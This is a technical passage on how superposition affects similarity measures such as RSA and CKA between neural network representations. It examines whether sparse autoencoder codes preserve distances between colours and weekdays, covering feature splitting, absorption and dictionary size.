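Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is the cosine between the two Gram matrices when each is written out as one long list. To derive it, Liu and colleagues assume that the features are "white", meaning that they have zero mean and equal variance and are uncorrelated. The numerator is the average of (zᵀGₐz′)(z′ᵀG_bz) over random pairs of inputs. Averaging over z′ turns z′z′ᵀ into the identity matrix, which leaves zᵀGₐG_bz, and averaging that over z gives Tr(GₐG_b). The result depends only on how the networks encode the features. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), another popular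 measure, has the same limit.

If both encodings are random and independent, the score is about d/(d + n). Each Gram matrix has n diagonal entries of about 1, which are the same in both networks, and about n² off-diagonal entries of typical size 1/√d, which are unrelated between the networks. When we multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the products, the diagonal contributes n and the rest cancels on average. But each matrix's sum of squares is about n + n²/d, because the squared off-diagonal entries are never negative and so don't cancel. The score is the ratio of these two sums, n/(n + n²/d), which simplifies to d/(d + n). For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, it is 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09.

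The same formula can compare a network with its own features if we replace one of the Gram matrices with the identity matrix. The raw similarities in one such network would correlate with the similarities between the feature lists at only √(d/(d + n)), or 0.30 in this example.

### Simulations

Liu and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. They generated 16,384 inputs from 1,000 features, keeping only the k strongest features in each input, with k between 2 and 64. They encoded the inputs with 200 pairs of random matrices for each setting. The scores closely matched the prediction and rose with the number of dimensions.

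The low scores did not mean that the networks had lost information. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, shows that a random encoding usually permits exact recovery once d reaches some multiple of k ln(n/k). Liu and colleagues used k ln(n/k) as their benchmark, noting that the true threshold could differ by a constant factor. For k = 2, the benchmark is about 12 dimensions. The formula for the score predicts about 0.01 at 12 dimensions and only 0.06 at five times as many.

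In a second set of simulations, each network had 1,000 features but the two networks shared only some of them. Pairs that shared fewer features sometimes scored higher than pairs that shared all of them. The formula reproduces this rank inversion. If two networks share all 1,000 features, with 50 active at a time, and have 450 and 150 dimensions, the predicted score is 0.20. If they share only 700 features but both have 450 dimensions, it is 0.22. RSA would rank the second pair as more similar even though it has less in common, because the extra dimensions reduce interference, which raises the score by more than the missing features lower it.

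Liu and colleagues also replaced the random matrices with trained ones. They trained pairs of encoders from different starting points to compress the same 1,024 features so that a matching decoder could recover them. This time they measured how well a linear regression could predict one network's activations from the other's. The predictions again got worse with compression. When they used the recovered features instead, the fit was nearly perfect until there were too few dimensions for recovery. SAEs trained only on the activations also restored much of the agreement, and SAE latents improved the fit for most of the pretrained vision models tested.

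This is limited evidence about quality spaces for two reasons. First, the SAEs had exactly the right dictionary size and number of active latents, which an analyst of a real network doesn't know. Second, regression can reweight the latents freely, so a good fit shows that the recovered features contain the right information, but not that distances between the sparse codes are right.

### Sparse inputs keep their distances

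A correlation of 0.09, or even 0.30, makes raw similarity sound nearly useless. But the mathematics that guarantees recovery also limits how far superposition can distort distances. The relevant condition is the restricted isometry property. An encoding A has this property for lists with up to s active features if, for every such list x,

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

where δ is a small number. The distance between two activations is ‖Az − Az′‖, which equals ‖A(z − z′)‖. If each input has at most k active features, then z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. An encoding that satisfies the condition for s = 2k therefore approximately preserves the distance between any two inputs. The pentagon fails it. The difference between "features 1 and 3" and "feature 2 at 0.62" has only three nonzero entries, and the encoding shrinks it to nothing.

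Recovering the features is less demanding than preserving the geometry. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) uses a standard result that δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, is enough for exact recovery. With δ = 0.41, a distance in activation space could be anywhere from 0.77 to 1.19 times the true one, so a network could keep every feature recoverable and still put many distances in the wrong order.

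Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case. For a random encoding, the error in a distance is about 1/√(2d) of that distance, or 7 per cent for 100 dimensions and 1 per cent for 4,096. The interference in a cosine between two unrelated inputs is about 1/√d, however many features are active. Two inputs with k features each have k² overlaps between them, which add up to about k/√d because their signs are random. The cosine is this sum divided by the product of the two lengths, which is about k, so k cancels.

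The network must also be able to recover its own features, and it can't run the elaborate methods of compressed sensing at every layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* studies a simpler decoder, with one linear step, a bias and a ReLU. If features are either on or off, this decoder can identify the active ones in almost all random combinations, as long as the number of active features is at most of order d/log n. If it must succeed on every combination, the limit is about √d, even for the best-spread directions. Ignoring constants, this limit is 10 active features in 100 dimensions and 64 in 4,096.

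### Near pairs and far pairs

RSA scores can be low while distances are nearly right because most random pairs of inputs share no features. If each input contains 10 of the 1,000 features at equal strength, about 90 per cent of random pairs share none, and most of the others share one. The true cosine of a pair is the number of shared features divided by 10, so nearly all the cosines are 0 or 0.1. Their standard deviation is about 1/√n, where n is the number of features, or 0.03.

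With 100 dimensions, interference adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times that of the true cosines. The true cosines have a variance of 0.001 and the errors have a variance of 0.01, so the true cosines account for 0.001/0.011 of the total variance, which is the 0.09 from before. RSA in effect compares how the two networks order thousands of pairs that are all about equally dissimilar, and interference mostly determines that order.

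Pairs that share many features are a different matter. Interference also gets smaller as the true cosine c approaches 1, because for a random encoding its standard deviation is about (1 − c²)/√d:

| Features shared, out of 10 | True cosine | Typical error, 100 dimensions | Typical error, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
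| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Among 10,000 unrelated inputs, the largest accidental cosine with a given input would be about 0.4 in 100 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096. An input that shares eight features with the given input would therefore not be mistaken for an unrelated one in either case, but an input that shares only three could be in 100 dimensions, though not in 4,096.

However, widening the network does not necessarily raise the RSA score, because the score depends on the ratio of dimensions to features. The error in a single cosine depends only on the number of dimensions. A network with 4,096 dimensions and 40,960 features would also score 0.09 against an independent copy, even though its typical cosine error is only 0.016.

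### Building the space from neighbours

This is fairly good news for a quality space built from JNDs, which depends only on small steps between neighbours. If an encoding preserves the length of each step to within 1 per cent, it preserves the length of any path made of such steps to the same accuracy. Superposition alone would then be a weak reason to prefer sparse codes to raw activations in a wide network.

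The main danger is a false shortcut between distant parts of the space. If two dissimilar inputs had nearly identical activations, as in the pentagon, the step between them would be too short, and so would every path that used it. The restricted isometry property rules this out for sufficiently sparse inputs, but not for inputs with too many active features.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks agree about neighbours more than about large-scale geometry. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and their captions. Earlier research had found that more capable models had more similar representations. Gröger and colleagues suspected that wide, deep models score higher partly by chance, so they repeatedly shuffled the captions to measure the similarity scores for unrelated inputs,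 and corrected for them. After the correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and linear CKA, which uses all pairs of inputs, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two models stayed near 0.85.

Liu and colleagues see this as consistent with superposition, because linear projections distort global distances but preserve local neighbourhoods, though they leave the formal analysis to others. The calculation above suggests a slightly different explanation. A random encoding distorts large and small distances by the same proportion, but large distances between sparse inputs are nearly all equal, so even a small proportional error can change their order. This may not be what happened in Gröger and colleagues' models, since a vision model and a language model need not share the same features,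 and Gröger and colleagues leave the cause open.

They also found that the models agreed about which inputs were neighbours but not about how far apart they were. This is a serious gap for a quality space, because a list of neighbours fixes distances only if each link stands for the same-sized step, as a JND does by definition. The tenth-nearest photograph may be barely distinguishable from the first or entirely different, depending on which photographs are in the set.

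Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the part about global geometry. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers before correcting for chance, which Shi and colleagues show can itself remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in corrected CKA kept its sign. So it is still uncertain whether large models are converging in global geometry.

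Their other results also make neighbour agreement harder to interpret. If a researcher keeps looking at ten neighbours while adding inputs, the tenth neighbour gets closer and the test becomes finer. Overlap between models then falls, at least partly because the test is finer. In some of their tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is the nearest 1 per cent of a varied collection, which is probably much coarser than a JND. Agreement at that scale doesn't show that two networks would agree about barely distinguishable shades of red.

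There is also little evidence yet about longer chains of neighbours. One way to compare them is to build a minimum spanning tree for each model, which connects all the inputs using the least total length. Vision and language models share some links in these trees, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour.

### White features and independent encodings

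One of the two assumptions behind the figure of 0.09 is that the features are white, which here includes having zero mean and equal variances. The formula still worked in Liu and colleagues' simulations, where the features were never negative and so had a nonzero mean. Unequal variances matter much more. When variances differ, we have to replace n in the formula with an effective number of features, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the variances of 1,000 features fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective number is only 34, and the predicted RSA score in 100 dimensions is about 0.75.

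Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found a similar result when they projected an image network's activations onto a limited number of random directions. Similarity to the original activations fell as they used fewer directions, but the few strongest patterns of variation were preserved best. A set of plain colour patches probably varies in only a few features, so raw similarities between the patches could be much more accurate than those between random photographs in the same network.

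The other assumption is that the two networks encode their features independently. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different random starting points, and almost no neuron in one network had a close counterpart in the other. But rotating a network's activations would also change what every neuron responds to while leaving all similarities the same, so mismatched neurons do not show that the similarities differ. Liu and colleagues' trained encoders are better evidence, because rotation doesn't affect how well linear regression predicts one set of activations from another. They also acknowledge that some visual features, such as faces, seem to have dedicated cells across individuals and species, which counts against this assumption.

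Both experiments used features that occurred independently, so training did not favour placing any two of them close together. Real features lack this independence. A network that learns separate features for scarlet and crimson may give them overlapping directions because it should respond similarly to the two colours. The overlap would appear off the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where it counts as interference under the theory. Two networks might well share this overlap, which would make their RSA score higher than the formula predicts. A sparse code that represented scarlet and crimson by two unrelated latents would remove a similarity that the network uses.

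## Defining similarity between sparse codes

Whether a sparse code loses the similarity between scarlet and crimson depends on both the dictionary and how we compare codes. Suppose three latents in a fixed, trained dictionary respond to red, yellow and blue. A reddish-orange patch has the code (4, 1, 0). The table compares it with three other patches. "Overlap" is the number of latents active for both patches divided by the number active for either.

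| Other patch | Code | Cosine | Overlap | City-block distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, twice as strong | (8, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Slightly bluish red | (4, 0, 1) | 0.94 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Yellowish orange | (1, 4, 0) | 0.47 | 1 | 6 |

The stronger patch is closest by cosine similarity, and the bluish red patch is closest by city-block distance. By overlap in active latents, the yellowish orange and reddish orange patches are identical because both activate the red and yellow latents.

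### What each measure assumes

Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions among the latents. This suits hue, which can stay the same as a light gets stronger, but it can discard brightness, as it can with raw activations. Cosine similarity also treats all pairs of different latents as equally dissimilar.

Overlap assumes that a quality depends on which latents are active, not how active they are. It is the natural way to compare Lau's neuronal addresses, where scarlet and crimson share two of their three neurons. Unlike cosine, it doesn't change when we rescale a latent. But it counts a latent barely above zero as much as the strongest one. This is a particular problem with TopK, which usually activates k latents however simple the input. A plain red patch may therefore share its colour latent with another patch but differ from it in dozens of trivial ones.

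Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type works best for concepts arranged in a particular way. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK latents compete with one another, so they suit concepts that differ in direction and each need about the same number of latents.

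For example, suppose the red and orange directions have a cosine of 0.62, and a ReLU latent fires only if it receives more than 0.7. A red input of length 1 gives the orange latent 0.62, which is too little to make it fire. A red input of length 2 gives it 1.24, so it fires, and the code for red now overlaps with the code for orange only because the input is stronger. In a TopK SAE whose encoder has no offsets, both inputs would activate the same latents.

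City-block distance treats the latents as separable dimensions. It changes under rotation, so it can be used to test whether the latents themselves matter. But when two codes share no active latents, the distance is just the sum of all their values. Weak red (1, 0, 0) is 2 away from weak blue (0, 0, 1) but 4 away from strong red (5, 0, 0). Placing weak red closer to weak blue might be right if weaker colours are darker, since very dark colours all approach black, but it would be wrong if the values recorded only how confidently the network detected each colour.

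A researcher can also weight the latents differently, because some fire on nearly every input and make all the codes look similar. The codes (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, but if the first latent fires on every input, that similarity isn't specific to these two. Weighting each latent by log(1/p), where p is the share of inputs that activate it, removes the first latent and reduces the cosine to 0. This assumes that rare properties matter more to similarity than common ones. The weights also depend on the dataset the analyst chose. Adding photographs of forests would lower the weight of latents that fire on green, but it wouldn't make two shades of green harder to tell apart.

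Weighting by importance fits the theory better. Multiplying each latent's value by its per-unit effect on the network's output cancels the arbitrary scaling. Halving the length of a latent's direction vector and doubling its value also halves its per-unit effect, so the weighted value stays the same. The analyst must still choose which output to measure, and a latent's effect can vary between inputs. No set of weights solves the scarlet and crimson problem, because weighting still compares each latent only with itself.

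### The decoder brings back raw similarity

Cosine similarity between two codes, c and c′, uses the inner product cᵀc′. If a scarlet latent is active in only one code and a crimson latent only in the other, they contribute nothing to this product. Using cᵀGc′ instead, where G = W_dᵀW_d is the decoder's Gram matrix, can account for their similarity. If the two latents have similar decoder directions, G has a large entry for that pair, and the new product includes it.

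Unfortunately, this takes us back to where we started. Since ŷ = W_d c + b_d,

cᵀGc′ = cᵀW_dᵀW_d c′ = (W_d c)ᵀ(W_d c′) = (ŷ − b_d)ᵀ(ŷ′ − b_d)

The Gram-weighted similarity of the codes is the inner product of the two reconstructions, measured from the decoder's bias. If e = y − ŷ is the reconstruction error, it equals

(y − b_d − e)ᵀ(y′ − b_d − e′)

With a perfect reconstruction, this is the inner product of the raw activations after subtracting the bias. For Euclidean distances, even the bias cancels:

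(c − c′)ᵀG(c − c′) = ‖ŷ − ŷ′‖²

By the triangle inequality, the distance ‖ŷ − ŷ′‖ differs from the raw distance ‖y − y′‖ by at most ‖e‖ + ‖e′‖.

The central dilemma for a quality space built from sparse codes is how to keep real relations between features without accidental interference between unrelated ones. Plain cosine similarity removes both, including any real relation between scarlet and crimson, and the Gram matrix restores both. Any advantage that Gram-weighted codes have over raw activations must come from the bias or from whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

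Subtracting the SAE's bias can change the similarity between activations a lot. For example, the activations (11, 1) and (11, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting a bias of (10, 0) from both reduces it to 0. However, anyone can subtract an average from raw activations without training an SAE.

Reconstruction error is a more serious problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in a language model's activations. An SAE that leaves 15 per cent unexplained has a typical error of about 39 per cent (√0.15) of an activation's typical distance from the mean. The activations for two barely distinguishable inputs may be much closer together than that, so the SAE preserves the distance between them only if it makes nearly the same error on both.

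Training an SAE pushes its codes apart. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) rewrites the training problem for an SAE with the older sparsity penalty so that the codes appear only through the table of inner products between them. With the latents suitably rescaled, the penalty becomes the sum of the table's entries, none of which can be negative because the codes have no negative values. The sparsity penalty is therefore a penalty on similarity, and two codes stay similar only to the extent that this helps reconstruct the activations. This result concerns optimal solutions, which a real SAE may not reach, but it explains why we shouldn't expect smoothness from sparse training.

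### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.62. Days two apart have a cosine of −0.22, and days three apart −0.90. If an SAE gives each day its own latent, the sparse codes of any two different days have a cosine of 0, so the cosines no longer reflect the order of the week. Weighting the comparison by the decoder's Gram matrix recovers the original cosines.

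Circles like this occur in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They count a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds that each have their own direction would never be active together. A circle can't be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate restricts the other and both are usually nonzero.

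To find such features, Engels and colleagues clustered SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time and checked the results for irreducible shapes. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, they found circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, the directions in which the points vary second and third most. The first component measured intensity, so the full shape was more like a cone.

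To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues also gave them problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 similar problems about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, despite having the circles.

For the two larger models, they trained a linear map from the five main components of the activations to a circle. They then moved the point for the problem's day to another day's position, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the problems. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried many other positions in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the position's angle.

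This is good evidence that the plane contains the information the models use to identify the day, but weaker evidence that they use the distances between days. A model that only looked up which of seven points it had received would also change its answer when the point moved. The days could then be in any order around the circle, as long as later layers had the right lookup table.

### Continuous ring or seven states

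Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the circle of days of the week represents time continuously. In Mistral, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts but reached a different conclusion. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week. When they moved an activation around the ring at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they moved it at a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, which could explain why earlier researchers had found the ring continuous.

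They also tested whether the spaces between days represented anything. Clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" produced shifts of similar size to the clock times. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Sentences that expressed uncertainty about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", moved activations towards the centre of the ring, not into the spaces between days along its edge.

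If the weekdays are seven states, having one latent per day gets the number of states right and adds none in between, but it loses the order of the days. That loss matters if the model uses the order. Gupta and colleagues cite other research in which a model arranged cyclic concepts in a circle but didn't use the circle for its calculations.

Results for weekdays may not apply to colours, because colours vary continuously and weekdays do not. Bhalla and colleagues found a curved surface for colours in Llama 3.1 8B, with a circular dimension for hue and a second dimension for lightness. They gave the model about 900 colours as the numerical codes that web designers use. When they moved activations between colours at layer 19 of 32, the probabilities of colour names changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that these changes might be less smooth at an early layer, though they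 leave colour to future work.

### How SAEs divide a curve

An SAE can represent a curve without giving each point its own latent. For a circle, it could use four latents, pointing right, left, up and down. Each point would then activate at most two of them, with values equal to the absolute values of its coordinates. This code is sparse and fairly smooth. Neighbouring days have cosines between 0.62 and 0.81, and this variation comes entirely from where the SAE happened to put its axes.

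Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on artificial data to see which solution they would learn. A manifold here is a smooth shape such as a circle or a sphere. On a circle of fixed radius, the SAEs used dozens of latents, each covering a short arc, which is called tiling. When the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, using more than about two latents per dimension, as in the four-latent solution, brought almost no gain.

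Varying the radius is probably more realistic, given the cones that Engels and colleagues found. Michaud and colleagues also checked whether neighbouring latents in real SAEs had nearly identical directions, as fine tiling would require. For example, if 24 latents are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97. They found few such pairs for the language model Gemma 2 2B and more for the vision model Inception-v1, though some of the latter could have been duplicate latents.

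SAEs trained on language models seem to do something messier. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Capture: the same small group of latents reconstructs the whole manifold.
- Shattering: different latents cover different parts, with little overlap.
- Dilution: many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the manifold.

In the experiments on artificial data, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when k was about 4. The five types of SAE trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than it had dimensions, and individual latents responded to limited, overlapping stretches of the manifold.

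Capture preserves much of the geometry in the similarities between codes, while shattering makes most pairs of codes equally different. With dilution, similarity depends on which latents the codes share. Some latents for calendar years responded to the final digit and fired on every tenth year, so 1953 might share more latents with 1963 than with 1954. That could reflect how the model handles numbers, but we would expect a timeline to place 1953 closer to 1954.

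### Distances within groups

Grouping latents offers a compromise between ignoring the decoder and using all of it. Suppose we sort the latents into groups, such as one for days and another for weather. For each group g, let c_g be its part of the code and W_g its decoder directions. We can then define

s(c, c′) = Σ_g (W_g c_g)ᵀ(W_g c′_g)

This keeps the overlaps within each group and ignores those between groups. If every latent forms its own group and all directions have length 1, the result is the ordinary inner product of the codes. If all latents are in one group, the result is the Gram-weighted product, which is the same as raw similarity.

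Suppose one sentence activates the Monday and rain latents and another activates only Tuesday. Monday's direction overlaps Tuesday's by 0.62, and rain's happens to overlap Tuesday's by 0.1. The similarity is 0.72 with the full Gram matrix, 0 with the plain inner product, and 0.62 with the grouped version, which restores the order of the days while keeping the code sparse.

Groups also let us combine the two kinds of distance that psychologists use for integral and separable dimensions:

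d(c, c′) = Σ_g ‖W_g(c_g − c′_g)‖

This distance is Euclidean within each group, and the distances for the groups are added together, as in city-block distance. Rotating the axes within a group doesn't change the total, which is what we want if hue, saturation and brightness are integral dimensions. Scaling individual latents doesn't change it either. Moving latents between groups does, so a researcher can compare her groups with random ones of the same sizes.

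Finding the groups is the difficult part. Engels and colleagues' method relies on related latents having similar directions, which works when an SAE tiles a circle finely. It fails for the four-latent solution because those directions are at right angles or opposite, even though all four latents describe the same circle. Dorrell shows that the directions also depend on when latents fire. Two latents that never switch off together can't have closely aligned directions in an optimal dictionary. Categories such as colours should be less affected, since mutually exclusive latents can have any arrangement of directions as long as they are all off at least half the time.

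Bhalla and colleagues compared decoder cosine with four measures based on when latents fire. They selected three latents each for colours, days and temperature, and checked whether each measure sorted the nine into the right groups. Decoder cosine failed, as did the correlation between activation values. The best results came from conditional co-activation, which is how often one latent fires when another does, and from the Ising model, a statistical model from physics. The Ising model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each fires and for the effects of other latents.

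The test covered only nine latents, which the researchers had chosen using labelled data. The Ising method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels, but Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable because many latents respond to several things at once. An analyst using the method must decide how strong a coupling has to be to count and whether a latent can belong to two groups.

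It is also unclear how much the sparse code itself contributes once we have the groups. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of recovering the shapes for days and colours from three latents each. Projecting the raw activations onto the space spanned by the latents' directions worked best, ahead of reconstructing from the latents' values or using those values as coordinates. Engels and colleagues also used an SAE to find a plane for weekdays in layer 8 of Mistral, then projected raw activations onto it. At layer 8, changing the day in this plane was slightly less effective than changing it in a plane found directly from the activations. At layer 6, the SAE's plane still worked well, while the other had almost no effect. In both studies, the SAE was most useful for choosing which part of activation space to look at.

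Even after projection, other content can shift activations within the chosen plane. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days together. When they compared the days in identical contexts and subtracted the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii. Researchers comparing colours within a group should therefore keep the rest of the input the same.

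### Co-activation and short steps

We could also use co-activation directly as the measure of similarity, replacing the decoder's Gram matrix with a matrix K that records how often each pair of latents fires together, with 1s on the diagonal. The similarity between codes c and c′ is then cᵀKc′. If red and orange often fire together, as do orange and yellow, but red and yellow never do, their entries might be 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Pure red then has a similarity of 0.3 to pure orange and 0 to pure yellow. This puts orange between red and yellow without using decoder directions, and the codes remain sparse.

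Latents can fire together because their qualities are similar or because the things they represent occur together. Latents for red and round might often fire together on photographs of tomatoes, but red isn't similar to round. Bhalla and colleagues warn against confusing similarity with co-occurrence, which is one reason they prefer Ising couplings. But those couplings are designed to identify which latents belong together, and they don't translate easily into distances. If a ring of weekdays is shattered into one latent per day, Monday excludes Thursday as well as Tuesday. Strong negative couplings would show that the days form a group, but not their order.

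Another option is to use the codes to measure only short distances, and add these up to get longer ones. Suppose that 24 latents tile the ring of hues at intervals of 15 degrees, and each hue divides its activation between the two nearest latents. If orange is 30 degrees from red and green is 120, neither shares a latent with red, so their codes are equally different from red's. But hues 5 degrees apart always share a latent, so we can count 5-degree steps instead, which puts orange 6 steps from red and green 24. This resembles the construction from just noticeable differences, and it preserves both sparseness and smoothness as long as neighbouring latents overlap.

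The choice of measure still matters for these steps. Three steps lead from one latent to the next, and the angles between successive codes are 27, 37 and 27 degrees. The middle step looks larger only because cosine similarity ignores the length of the codes. All three steps are equal by Euclidean or city-block distance.

The analyst also has to choose how finely to space the inputs and how close two codes must be to count as neighbours. The chain of neighbours breaks if the inputs are too far apart or the SAE has split the ring into separate pieces. A threshold that is too loose creates false shortcuts. For example, a latent for final digits could make 1953 and 1963 neighbours.

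## Varying the size of the dictionary

How finely an SAE divides the colours depends partly on its number of latents, which the analyst chooses before training. Two SAEs of different sizes can give different results about which colours are alike, even when trained on the same activations.

### Scarlet and crimson

Suppose a network represents scarlet as a shared red direction plus half a unit of a direction of its own. It represents crimson in the same way, with a different direction of its own. If the three directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the activations are:

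- scarlet: (1, 0.5, 0)
- crimson: (1, 0, 0.5)

The two shades have an inner product of 1 and each has a length of √1.25, so their cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. They are similar only because they share the red direction. None of the similarity comes from interference, because the directions don't overlap.

A dictionary with a single red latent gives both shades the code (1), so the cosine between their codes is 1. It loses what is distinctive about each shade, which is 20 per cent of the squared length (0.25 out of 1.25). A dictionary with one latent for each shade reconstructs both perfectly. The codes are then (1.12, 0) and (0, 1.12), and their cosine is 0. The Euclidean distance between the codes is 0 with the smaller dictionary and 1.58 with the larger one, compared with 0.71 between the raw activations.

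A dictionary with three latents could get the similarity right. If one latent stood for red and the other two for what is distinctive about each shade, the codes would equal the activations and the cosine would be 0.8. But training with the older sparsity penalty favours a dictionary that gives each shade its own latent, which makes scarlet and crimson unrelated. Both dictionaries reconstruct scarlet perfectly, so the penalty decides between them. It adds up the values in the code, which come to 1.5 for scarlet in the first dictionary and 1.12 in the second.

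### Splitting a latent

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the first large studies of SAEs, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this effect feature splitting.

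One of the three latents responded more to letters and another to digits. Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated the third and found that they were base64 encodings of ordinary text. The letter and digit latents promoted mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent gave much less weight to digits. This is as expected, because adjacent digits are combined into a single token, so one digit token never follows another. Treating all base64 as one quality would therefore have hidden a difference in the model's predictions.

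Bricken and colleagues also found that latents for similar things had decoder directions at small angles to one another. They suggested this is because such latents have similar effects on the model's output. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with a broader latent. If so, the choice of size matters less than it seems, because dictionaries of every size would describe the same clusters in more or less detail.

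However, a plain comparison of codes ignores the angles between latents, so it misses the clusters. Bricken and colleagues also traced latents for mathematical and scientific writing through three dictionary sizes and found the refinement "more complex than a tree", with latents merging as well as splitting. An analyst therefore cannot always recover the coarse description by adding up the finer latents.

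### Absorption

Splitting all the reds evenly at least treats them alike. Suppose the network also represents ruby, again as red plus half a unit of ruby's own direction, but the dictionary has room for only two red latents. If scarlet is by far the most common, the SAE may give it a latent of its own and use the other for crimson and ruby. An analyst looking at examples would probably label the second latent "red", since it fires on every red except scarlet.

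The table gives the cosines for each dictionary. It includes a blue patch, which shares no direction with the reds and always has its own latent.

| Dictionary | Scarlet and crimson | Crimson and ruby | Scarlet and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw activations) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One latent for all reds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One latent for each shade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One for red, one for each shade's own part | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
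| One for scarlet, one for other reds | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, scarlet is as different from the other reds as it is from blue, while crimson and ruby are identical. Nothing in the network corresponds to this, since the three reds are equally similar to one another in the raw activations.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this failure and found a clear case in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in an SAE with about 16,000 latents seemed to detect words beginning with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching this latent off made the model much worse at identifying the first letter of "short", but had no significant effect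 if the "starts with S" part of its direction was removed first. The model was therefore still using the fact that "short" begins with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this fact did not fire.

They also reproduced absorption with artificial data. They generated activations from four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature did not fire if the specific feature was present. Since the features were at right angles, superposition can't be the cause.

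Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. So an analyst who enlarges the dictionary to capture finer shades also increases the risk of isolating some of them.

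### Stitching dictionaries together

A larger dictionary might still be better if it kept everything in the smaller one and added what was missing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries do this. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones. Their main experiments used eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

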